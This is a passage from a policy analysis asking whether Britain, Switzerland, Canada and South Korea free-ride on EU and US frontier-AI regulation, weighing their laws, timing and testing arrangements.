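Narayan made a different argument at Labour's autumn conference, saying that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and he claimed that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

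This is a poor argument. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed, and copying without permission is not banned outright but risks a civil lawsuit. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Britons are at risk mainly from models built elsewhere, so they would gain little protection even if nobody could build one in Britain.

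Narayan (2026) made a better case on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London. He recalled that early laws against child labour in mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. That changed with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that a state needs expertise as well as laws, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

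The history only partly supports Narayan. The Factory Act of 1833 gave inspectors a legal right to enter any mill, whereas the AI Security Institute has to be invited in. In the same speech, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Carrillo (2026), in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*, reports the remark among several measures to protect Britain. The advice is good, but no British law requires companies to follow it.

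### Would a law cost Britain access?

British customers get access to models once companies release them, and the institute gets access to some models beforehand. A company that left the British market would lose revenue from its customers there, while one that only stopped sending early versions to the institute would lose some expert advice and perhaps some goodwill. A threat to withhold early access is therefore more believable than a threat to leave the market, and the press has reported that officials fear it. According to Constantin, they think that creating a new regulator could lead to the institute losing its early access to American models.

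Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. If a British frontier law had the same effect as all the EU's extra rules together, about one more release in 25 would arrive late or not at all. This would fall far short of cutting British customers off, though it would still harm them, particularly if the missing model was the one that hospitals needed to find holes in their software.

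The comparison may understate how much AI regulation delays releases, because the EU has more than six times as many people as Britain, which gives companies more reason to put up with its rules. It may also overstate the effect, since the EU's rules on privacy and large platforms probably account for some of its delays. A share of all releases is also weak evidence about the most capable models, which are the ones Reynolds was worried about.

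Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This may be consistent with his own committee's description of most leading developers as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Britain can't order a Californian company to change how it trains models in California, but it can forbid the company to sell in Britain until it makes the change, which is how the AI Act reaches the same companies. South Korea has had a law with duties for the largest models since January 2026, so a single country can pass one. Reynolds has a stronger case if he means that a medium-sized country could not enforce much by itself.

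The institute's early access to models depends on the American government as well as on companies that may dislike regulation. Narayan's written statement describes weeks of work with the companies and the US government to keep that access, and the White House has asked companies to hold models back from the institute. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records Byrne's remark, in evidence to MPs in July, that the United States had recently delayed British access to some advanced models. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so not having one doesn't guarantee access.

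A law would not guarantee access to models either. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, wants a British regulator that can compel companies to hand over models for testing. This power would help against a reluctant company. But if the US government had told an American company not to cooperate, a British fine would punish the company for obeying its own government.

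The 2024 position paper suggested that the institute remain a technical body that companies trust, and that Britain create a separate regulator if it eventually needed one. This is sensible, but it would not protect the institute from a company that retaliated against Britain as a whole.

Ministers do not seem to apply the access argument consistently. If any legal duty to undergo testing could drive companies away, the clause in the cyber bill should worry Reynolds too, assuming Smith describes it correctly. Perhaps the government thinks the risk is worth taking for power stations and hospitals. In that case it accepts that the size of the risk depends on what the law requires, and the debate should be about how to design the law.

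### Britain on the five tests

Ministers' stated reasons give no sign of reliance on the EU. Neither Narayan's written statement nor the Prime Minister's announcement of 30 November mentions EU rules, and Narayan says that the government must understand the risks "for itself" rather than rely solely on the companies. Ministers' reasons fit other explanations. Holding back from regulation for fear of losing products is a form of regulatory competition, and Reynolds's point about a single country is a claim about lack of power. But a free-riding government would have good reason not to mention the EU, so this is only weak evidence against free-riding.

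The dates are more informative.

| Date | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | White paper leaves AI to existing regulators | Negotiations on the AI Act continue |
| December 2023 | AI Safety Institute has just opened | Negotiators agree on the Act, including duties for general-purpose models |
| July–August 2024 | Labour promises binding rules | The Act enters into force |
| 2025 | Ministers put off their bill | Duties for frontier models start to apply |
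| August–October 2026 | Government tables the AI clause in the cyber bill | Commission starts to enforce those duties |

Labour promised a law when the text of the AI Act was already final. A government that saw the Act as a substitute for its own law would more likely have dropped the idea then. The delay in 2025 fits free-riding better, because EU duties were about to take effect, but Trump had just returned to office, which may also explain the delay. In the autumn of 2026, British ministers sought new powers even though EU enforcement had just begun. They were responding to cyberattacks and runaway AI agents, and no change in Brussels explains the timing.

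Britain's early record fits the explanation that it was waiting to learn more before legislating. This was the Conservatives' official position in 2024, and a peer was still attacking the government's "wait-and-see" approach in a Lords debate in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But a good deal of evidence has since arrived. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes an exchange in which Burnham read out a letter from the institute, which warned that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Waiting for the government's own experts to be alarmed is therefore no longer a reason to delay.

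Britain's response to weaker EU rules is hard to judge, because the amendments of July 2026 mainly postponed the rules on high-risk uses, such as software for managing workers, and left the duties on frontier models in place. Two months later, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the British legal landscape "patchy and confused" and said that no single body coordinated regulation. The report's examples include AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason. There was no sign that Britain was making up for the EU's delay. This is weak evidence against free-riding on the high-risk rules, although two months is very little time for a government to draft anything.

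If Britain were free-riding, it would do least where EU rules protect Britons most. One part of the record fits this pattern: Britain has banned the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, but has no law on how companies train frontier models. EU rules on training probably help Britons most, whereas companies can filter out intimate images country by country, so EU rules on those need not help anyone in Britain. But the same pattern would appear if Britain simply lacked power over foreign companies, because the police can deal with someone in Britain who makes such an image much more easily than with a laboratory in California.

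The rest of Britain's record doesn't fit free-riding. A serious incident report sent to the EU does little for the British government, so a free-rider would want its own reporting duty, and Britain still has none for frontier developers. Britain also spends heavily on tests that other countries can use, which a free-rider would leave to someone else.

Those tests also affect whether Britain contributes to its neighbour's rules. Britain doesn't fund the AI Office, but when the institute publishes evidence of a danger in a model on sale in both markets, the AI Office learns something it would otherwise have had to discover or request. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. If the AI Office uses that help in its enforcement, Britain is contributing in kind, and its lack of a law is not free-riding under the strict definition.

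### Free-riding on rules alone

Britain could still be free-riding on rules while contributing its share of testing, because rules and testing are different goods. If the value a government places on protection is proportional to population, and the EU's is 100, Britain's is about 15. Under the two-government formula, Britain would then spend nothing on rules of its own once the spillover, s, reached just 0.15. The EU's duties on training and security might well produce that much spillover, since companies can hardly confine their compliance to Europe.

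The formula would predict the same for testing if the EU tested as heavily as it regulates. But according to the 2024 position paper, Britain's AI safety institute was the first national one and is the best funded. It gives the government expert advice and influence that reading someone else's reports would not. On testing, Britain is the large ally, whose contribution others can rely on. An unwritten division of labour, in which the EU makes the rules and Britain does much of the testing, would be reasonable for both.

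There is little evidence that anyone in London planned it that way. Britain's response would settle the matter if the EU repealed its duties on frontier models. A free-rider would then have a new reason to pass its own law, but Reynolds would have an even stronger reason not to, because Britain would look easier to abandon if it regulated without its largest neighbour. Access and relations with Washington are enough to explain the delays since 2025, so free-riding is at most a secondary motive.

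The access argument is much weaker against a modest law that relies on the EU's. Companies already write safety reports and incident reports for the AI Office, and Parliament could require them to send a copy to London. This would partly close two of the committee's ten gaps at very little cost to the companies. It is hard to believe that any of them would leave the British market over it, so fear of losing the models would not be a convincing reason for ministers to refuse.

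## Switzerland and Canada: small economies beside a larger regulator

Switzerland seems the country most likely to free-ride on the EU's AI rules. It has nine million people, is almost surrounded by EU members, and already accepts most EU-approved goods without a second check. On the population-based scale used for Britain, with the EU at 100, Switzerland places a value of 2 on protection. Under the two-government formula, the Swiss would spend nothing on their own rules once the spillover, s, reached 0.02, so almost any benefit from across the border would be enough to make them free-ride completely.

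Swiss officials, however, have written about the EU AI Act mainly as a problem for exporters.

### Three options for Bern

In November 2023 the Federal Council, the seven ministers who govern Switzerland, ordered a review of how the country might regulate AI. The result was BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). BAKOM, the federal communications office, set out three options, each going further than the one before:

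1. Switzerland could go on adapting its laws sector by sector, without coordinating the work across government.
2. It could also ratify the Council of Europe's AI Convention, a human rights treaty, and do either the minimum or somewhat more to put it into effect.
3. It could do all of this and regulate AI products along the lines of the EU AI Act.

Many officials doubted that the first option would be enough. BAKOM surveyed 66 federal offices in spring 2024, and 41 replied. Most of those 41 thought that purely sectoral rules were insufficient, and 80 per cent were at least open to an approach that covered all sectors. They argued that sectors share many problems, such as decisions nobody can explain, and that separate efforts might not produce rules everywhere in time. (The 25 offices that did not reply may have cared less about AI, so the survey probably overstates the demand for common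 rules.)

Companies were more cautious. Very few answered BAKOM's questionnaire about the AI Act, but in meetings business representatives often said that Switzerland should wait to see how EU member states put the Act into practice. Some also opposed a "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss rules that contradict the EU's or go beyond them.

A company that asks for no "Swiss finish", meaning no Swiss requirements on top of the EU's, wants to avoid complying with two sets of rules. This isn't free-riding, although it sounds like leaving the work to the EU, because the company would want the same thing if the EU's rules protected nobody in Switzerland.

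BAKOM did not count on EU rules to protect Swiss residents either, although it had several chances to raise the idea. Under the first option, it expected gaps and contradictions between sectors and warned that Swiss law might fail to protect fundamental rights adequately or in time, but it did not suggest that the EU would fill those gaps. Under the third option, it gave easier access to the EU market as the advantage of following the AI Act and a great deal of regulation as the drawback. It discussed general-purpose models in only a few sentences, as something their Swiss providers should watch out for.

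BAKOM's technical review of the options doesn't argue that the EU's law already protects Switzerland. That omission is somewhat better evidence that ministers didn't hold this view than the same omission from a minister's speech would be, because BAKOM's job was to collect respectable arguments for doing little, and this would have been one. But officials wrote the review for publication, so ministers may still have held this view privately.

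### A treaty that hardly touches frontier models

The Federal Council chose the second option on 12 February 2025. According to BAKOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government will ratify the Convention and keep the necessary legal changes as sector-specific as possible. It plans general rules only for key areas of fundamental rights, such as data protection. It will otherwise rely on guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments.

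The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Convention is the first binding treaty on AI, and 57 countries negotiated it under a Swiss chair. Governments that join must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They need a framework for assessing the risks of AI systems, legal remedies for people whose rights AI has violated, and effective supervision. They must also consider whether a ban or moratorium is necessary, but the Convention doesn't require them to impose one.

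The treaty applies directly to public bodies, such as a tax office that uses AI to decide whom to audit. For private developers, each government must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose and declare how it will do so. BAKOM concluded that industry self-regulation would not be enough, but a government can still implement the treaty very lightly. In the minimal version BAKOM sketched, only public bodies and a limited group of private ones would have to assess risks, and supervisors could investigate them but not impose penalties.

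In Switzerland, the duties on companies would also apply only where fundamental rights apply between private parties. One such right is equal pay for women and men, so the treaty might matter to an employer whose software sets wages.

A frontier developer could therefore sell its models in a country that fully complied with the Convention without that country's government ever contacting it. The Convention has no category for general-purpose models, no threshold of computing power, and no duty to test a model before release or to protect its weights. It excludes defence and most research and development, and lets governments exclude national security. A government could use the clause on risk assessment to require tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, since a pandemic threatens the right to life, but the Convention doesn't oblige it to.

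*Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), from Switzerland's federal justice office (Bundesamt für Justiz), contrasts the Convention's general principles for states with the AI Act's detailed duties for companies. The office considered the two complementary, so ratifying the Convention would not substitute for detailed company duties like those in the AI Act.

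Even this modest law is late. In May 2025, the government expected to publish a draft for consultation at the end of 2026, according to datenrecht.ch, a website on data law. It now plans to do so in spring 2027. The draft will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Parliament must then debate it, and opponents of the treaty can demand a referendum, so companies are unlikely to face new duties soon.

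By October 2026, the Swiss government had produced two documents for the voluntary part of its plan. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) describes them as an overview of federal offices' work on AI in their sectors and a toolkit for companies and associations that want to write their own code of conduct.

In November the government opposed a more direct attempt to deal with severe risks. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat in the lower house of parliament, had tabled a motion with 14 co-signatories. It would have instructed ministers to use the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 to start work on an ambitious, legally binding agreement on serious risks from very capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government shared some of the concern but rejected the motion. (Parliament has the final say on motions.)

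If Switzerland were held back only by its lack of power over foreign developers, it should welcome such a treaty, which could bind the governments that have that power. A government might oppose one because it is free-riding and fears having to contribute, or because it wants to attract AI companies. Statements by Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, give some support to the second explanation. Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reports that in July he called international governance of AI a good thing if it is "minimal". La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l'IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026) lists his aims for Geneva, with promoting Switzerland's appeal to AI companies first and international cooperation second.

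### Twelve of twenty product sectors

Swiss officials worry about the AI Act largely because of an agreement on product testing. A manufacturer often needs an independent body to confirm that a product, such as a lift or a ventilator, meets safety rules before it can be sold. Under the Swiss-EU agreement on conformity assessment, one check is enough for both markets. A Swiss body can assess a machine against Swiss rules that the EU accepts as equivalent, and the manufacturer can then sell it in Germany without appointing a representative there. The agreement covers about two-thirds of Swiss-EU trade in industrial products, by value.

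The mutual recognition agreement between Switzerland and the EU names 20 product sectors, and the AI Act affects 12 of them when the products contain AI. The Bundesamt für Justiz lists the 12 as machinery, protective equipment, toys, medical devices, gas appliances, pressure equipment, radio and telecoms equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, lifts, cableways, motor vehicles and tractors. If AI controls a lift's brakes, for example, and the lift needs an independent check, the Act treats that AI as high-risk. The agreement does not cover the new AI requirements, so a Swiss manufacturer would need an EU body to assess the AI as well, and a representative in the EU.

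To remove this obstacle, Switzerland would have to adopt the relevant product rules from the Act, and the EU would have to agree to extend the agreement. Swiss legislation alone would not be enough, as makers of medical devices found out in May 2021. Swiss law on their products already matched the EU's, but the EU refused to update that part of the agreement because wider negotiations with Switzerland had stalled. BAKOM did not expect an extension to AI before 2028. A Swiss government that cares mainly about exports therefore has little to gain from copying the Act early.

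The agreement also brings some EU protection into Switzerland. When a hospital in Basel buys a scanner from Germany, it can rely on an EU body's assessment, which will include the scanner's AI once the high-risk rules apply. Frontier models get no such check, because none of the agreement's 20 sectors covers chatbots and the Act doesn't require an independent body to certify a general-purpose model before release.

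### The case for light rules

The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the February 2025 decision. In *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, it argues that Switzerland should rely on its existing law and change it only where there is a specific need. It wants principle-based rules that will still work as the technology changes, saying that only these would let people and companies benefit fully from AI. At the time of BAKOM's review, it opposed an AI law modelled on the EU's.

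The official analyses support much of this. Swiss liability law uses broad clauses that courts can apply to new technology, and criminal law generally covers a person who deliberately uses AI to commit a crime. The EU's record also supports economiesuisse's case. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI centre at the Swiss university EPFL, called the Act "a premature sea of vagueness" (Ibrahim, 2025, *EU backslides on AI rules*). The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. If Switzerland had copied those rules in 2024, it would probably have had to postpone them too.

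Critics think the government greatly underestimates the danger. The Social Democrat Hurni (2026), in *IA*, argues that minimal regulation maximises the danger and that Switzerland has a decisive role to play. The Green politician Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, describes a critical moment in human history and presents trust as a route to innovation rather than an obstacle to it. The concern extends beyond the left, as Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reports that members of every group in the lower house want global AI risks at the centre of the government's plans for Geneva.

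The most specific criticism comes from the law firm Wenger Vieli, whose *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an* warns that existing Swiss law has hardly any tools against systemic risks, meaning those that threaten a whole society or economy. It is also unclear how Switzerland will treat practices that the EU bans, such as using software to read employees' emotions at work.

economiesuisse's case is good for something like a bank's credit software, because a customer whom the software treats unfairly can find the bank and sue it. It is much weaker for frontier models. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, a lawsuit against a Californian company comes too late, and no company could pay for all the damage anyway.

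### Switzerland on the five tests

The timing of Switzerland's plans for AI regulation is evidence against free-riding. In 2019, a working group of federal officials concluded that existing law was broadly sufficient for AI. The Federal Council ordered a new review in November 2023, weeks before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, and asked for options compatible with the Act. If Switzerland had been free-riding, its plans should have shrunk as the Act became more likely, but they grew. Ibrahim thinks the Act pushed the government to consider more precise rules, just as the EU's privacy law had led it to revise its own privacy law.

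The Swiss response to weaker EU rules doesn't fit free-riding either. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules, the Swiss lawyer David Vasella told Ibrahim that the delay was dangerous for Swiss citizens too, because harmful applications would keep developing. A free-rider would have started to replace the lost protection, but the Swiss consultation slipped from the end of 2026 to spring 2027.

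Ibrahim had predicted something like this, writing that Bern might find "convenient pretexts" to slow down. The delay of a few months may also be ordinary lateness. But if the government cares mainly about market access, the EU's own delay gave it less reason to hurry, because the high-risk rules won't apply to Swiss exports of lifts and machinery until August 2028, a year later than previously scheduled.

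The best evidence for free-riding is the choice of subjects for the Swiss law. It will cover matters such as discrimination and unexplained decisions, where companies can easily treat Swiss and EU customers differently. The published plans contain no specific duties for developers of frontier models, whose training and security measures probably bring the Swiss the largest spillover from the EU. But as in Britain, a lack of power over foreign developers would produce the same pattern, and the choice of a human rights treaty also explains most of the subjects.

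Switzerland pays nothing towards the EU's enforcement of its AI rules. It helped negotiate a treaty that other countries can use, but the treaty doesn't make the AI Office's work cheaper or better.

Officials' stated reasons, such as innovation and public trust, are consistent with almost any explanation. Rösti's wish to attract AI companies is more informative. Swiss ministers also face American pressure. Ibrahim notes that during tariff talks, the government promised Washington not to introduce taxes on digital services. The evidence points more to regulatory competition and waiting than to free-riding.

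If Switzerland is nevertheless free-riding on frontier rules, other countries lose very little, since its contribution would be about 2 units compared with the EU's 100. The Swiss have more to lose, because their government is accepting whatever protection the EU provides, which BAKOM's review did not measure.

### The Canadian bill that died

Canada's nearest large regulator is the United States, which has about eight times as many people, so if the United States values protection at 100, Canada values it at about 12. The spillover would therefore have to be much larger for Canada than for Switzerland before the formula predicted zero spending.

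Canada also came much closer to having an AI law. In autumn 2024, BAKOM listed it among the countries furthest along in preparing binding AI rules and noted that its bill followed the EU's risk-based approach. At that point Canada was copying part of the EU's approach rather than using EU law as a reason not to pass its own.

The bill was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have applied mainly to "high-impact" AI systems. Those responsible for one would have had to:

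- identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased results
- check whether their safeguards worked, and keep records
- publish a plain-language description of the system
- tell the minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to.

The minister could have ordered an audit, or made a company stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The worst offences included knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, if that harm then occurred. For these, companies would have faced fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and individuals could have gone to prison.

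AIDA originally left the definition of high-impact systems to later regulations. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, Champagne proposed amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system and would have required developers of general-purpose systems to assess and reduce risks before offering them in Canada. These requirements would have been Canada's own, weaker version of the EU's rules on frontier models.

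Companies complained that the bill was vague, and civil society groups objected that the ministry promoting the AI industry would also police it. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and meant the bill lapsed.

Mark Carney's government, which took office in March 2025, did not bring AIDA back in its original form. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said in June that the country would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and focus more on AI's economic benefits. He also doubted that Canada could achieve much on its own while the United States and China were unwilling to accept constraints. Companies could still follow the voluntary code on generative AI that Canada published in 2023.

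Canadian ministers threatened a new kind of rule in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account for violent content in June 2025 but had not told the police. Solomon summoned the company to Ottawa, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not make them quickly. The dispute was over when a company should report a dangerous user, not how it should test a model.

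### What American rules do for Canadians

Canadians can benefit from laws in two American states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

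SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who warn of serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. After negotiations over the final text, the act closely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

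US federal arrangements are officially voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

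| Duty or promise | Who gets the information | What Canadians get |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework (California, New York) | Anyone | Nearly the full benefit, if the company follows it for all its models |
| Report on a new frontier model (California) | Anyone | Information about a model they may use too |
| Incident reports (California, New York) | Mainly state officials | Perhaps a repaired model, but not the report |
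| Summaries of risks from internal use (California) | State officials | Some protection if the company becomes more careful |
| Early access for testers (federal, voluntary) | The US government | A safer model, if the company fixes what the testers find |
| Outside auditors (federal, voluntary) | The company and its auditors | Whatever improvements the company makes |

SB 53 suits Canadians better than the AI Act does in some ways. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident, wherever they live, whereas Article 55 of the AI Act covers risks "at Union level". California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's may miss, so it gives Canadians some protection if such a model escapes the company's control.

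But California's law is much weaker in other ways. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue, whereas an EU fine could reach hundreds of millions of euros. SB 53 also doesn't let California block the release of a dangerous model. Canadians who want protection backed by large penalties are therefore relying at least as much on the EU as on California.

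The American protection may not last, either. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. Companies can also abandon voluntary promises, and Canada would have no vote in any of this. (It could also lose access to the models themselves, since Washington has limited foreign access to some of them.)

None of these rules would obviously have helped in Tumbler Ridge. A user's violent messages are not a critical safety incident under California's law. A duty to call the police in British Columbia is divisible, and only Canada has much reason to impose it.

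### Canada on the five tests

AIDA died eight months before California's governor signed SB 53 and eleven months before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, whereas if Canada were free-riding on these American laws, the bill should have died after they passed. Its death was also largely an accident of party politics. The new government's choice not to revive it does need explaining, but Solomon announced his change of emphasis before either state law was in place.

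Canada's response to weaker American rules fits regulatory competition much better than free-riding. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, two weeks after AIDA died. If Canada had been relying on American oversight, it now had a good reason to write its own rules, but Solomon promised less emphasis on regulation.

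The EU's later delay of its high-risk rules is weaker evidence about Canada. Canadian ministers threatened OpenAI with changes in February 2026, three months after the Commission proposed the delay, but they were responding to a shooting in Canada. They were also demanding action on a matter where EU rules gave Canadians no clear protection. A free-rider would act on such a matter and leave frontier testing to others. But any government would act on it after a local tragedy, which is the simpler explanation.

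Solomon's stated reasons also fit explanations other than free-riding. His emphasis on the economy suggests regulatory competition, and his doubts about acting alone suggest a lack of power. Canada also has an AI safety institute. If American or European regulators use its research, Canada is contributing in kind, though it pays nothing towards their rules.

A binding American law on frontier models would help distinguish between these explanations. If Canada is free-riding, such a law would give it even less reason to pass its own. If ministers are holding back because they fear losing business to the United States, or think Canada is too weak to act by itself, the law would remove much of their reason for waiting.

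## South Korea, Japan, Singapore and other Asian responses

South Korea passed a law with safety duties for frontier developers on 26 December 2024, less than five months after the EU AI Act entered into force. A free-riding government would more likely have relied on the EU to regulate those developers. Japan and Singapore, where people use many of the same models, have no binding duties of this kind, so the EU's law alone can't explain how Asian governments responded.

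### What the Korean law requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) is the fullest account of it in English. Article 32 of the Act covers AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and report the results of both to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

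A government decree sets the Article 32 threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the same as California's. To be covered, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk that could broadly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. Park cites estimates of 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, and knew of no Korean model above the threshold. Article 32 therefore applied to a few American companies at most when it took effect.

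The act has a separate set of duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring, loans and medical devices. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that one system can come under both sets.

The act covers foreign companies whose activities abroad affect the Korean market or Korean users. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, a company with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, 10 billion won from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. The representative is legally responsible for answering the government's inquiries, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). OpenAI and Google were the obvious candidates when the ministry presented its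 plans in September 2025, judging by the headline of Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), roughly what a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in every minute. Cooley lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about the use of AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. A developer that neglected its risk assessment would therefore be fined only if it also ignored an order to carry one out. The ministry's power to suspend an unsafe service is a much bigger threat, since a company whose service is suspended could lose all its Korean customers.

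The ministry is also delaying investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in serious cases such as loss of life. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a promise in ministry documents of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". But *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves. Companies have had to comply since January 2026, but they risk little before January 2027 if they don't.

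Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has recommended this lenient first year to other governments, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026). The law regulates AWS, so the company has a clear reason to favour leniency.

### Why Korea did not leave the work to Brussels

Korean officials have presented the act mainly as industrial policy. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports the ministry's view that the act exists primarily to help the domestic AI sector grow, with some baseline safeguards. An official told journalists that the law passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going", according to CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures*. The act's contents support this description. Of the articles listed by KLRI (2026), a Korean legal research institute, 17 promote AI technology and the AI industry, while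 six set out what companies must do to make AI safe and transparent.

Park attributes the six to the ministry's political interests. The part of the ministry that handles AI grew out of a telecoms regulator with a long history of extending its authority, and a law covering every sector would give it power over AI before other ministries could claim it. The ministry also needed support from progressive lawmakers and civil society groups, who wanted an EU-style law. Ministry officials have hinted that they accepted the regulation to win political support for the promotion measures.

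Park isn't a neutral observer, since he advised the ministry in 2021 against following the EU and later worked on proposals to amend the law. But he is open about this, and his account explains why a ministry so keen on growth wrote any duties at all, which the official reasons don't.

The timing of South Korea's AI legislation is good evidence against free-riding. BAKOM's *Analyse der Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz in verschiedenen Ländern und Weltregionen* (2024), a survey of 20 countries for the Swiss government, describes a Korean bill of February 2023 that followed the principle "allow first, regulate later". The bill contained no duties or penalties to make providers deal with AI's risks, but the law of December 2024 had both. Korea therefore made its plans stricter while the EU was finishing its own law, when a free-rider would be expected to weaken them.

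Park calls South Korea's AI act a milder version of the EU's, but Article 32 also drew partly on SB 1047, a Californian bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. The term "high-impact AI" came from Canada's failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

Korea's response to weaker EU rules also doesn't fit free-riding. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing its rules for high-risk AI. Two months later the Korean ministry published guidelines that interpreted "high-impact" narrowly, and the ministry thought few uses qualified apart from highly automated cars. Park sees this as part of an international turn towards lighter rules, to which the EU's retreat contributed.

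Since then, South Korea has amended the act to encourage AI use, and members of parliament have proposed stricter rules. The amendments, which took effect on 21 July 2026, require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and they provide support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine further bills to amend the act in about six weeks of summer. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, because its sponsors think the current law handles them poorly.

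On 6 November the presidential council on AI strategy adopted principles for all this legislation (summarised in 김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Under these principles, ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties rather than add to them. But they should legislate quickly if misuse of AI endangers people and existing law can't deal with it. The council also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan.

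Korea shares the British government's fear of losing access to American models. In August the council's new vice-chairman, Ha Jung-woo, warned that US export controls on the best models could return at any time, as they had in June for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that Ha thinks Korea should keep building its own AI in response. Park adds that the government carefully considered American companies' views on the act, partly to keep access to their technology.

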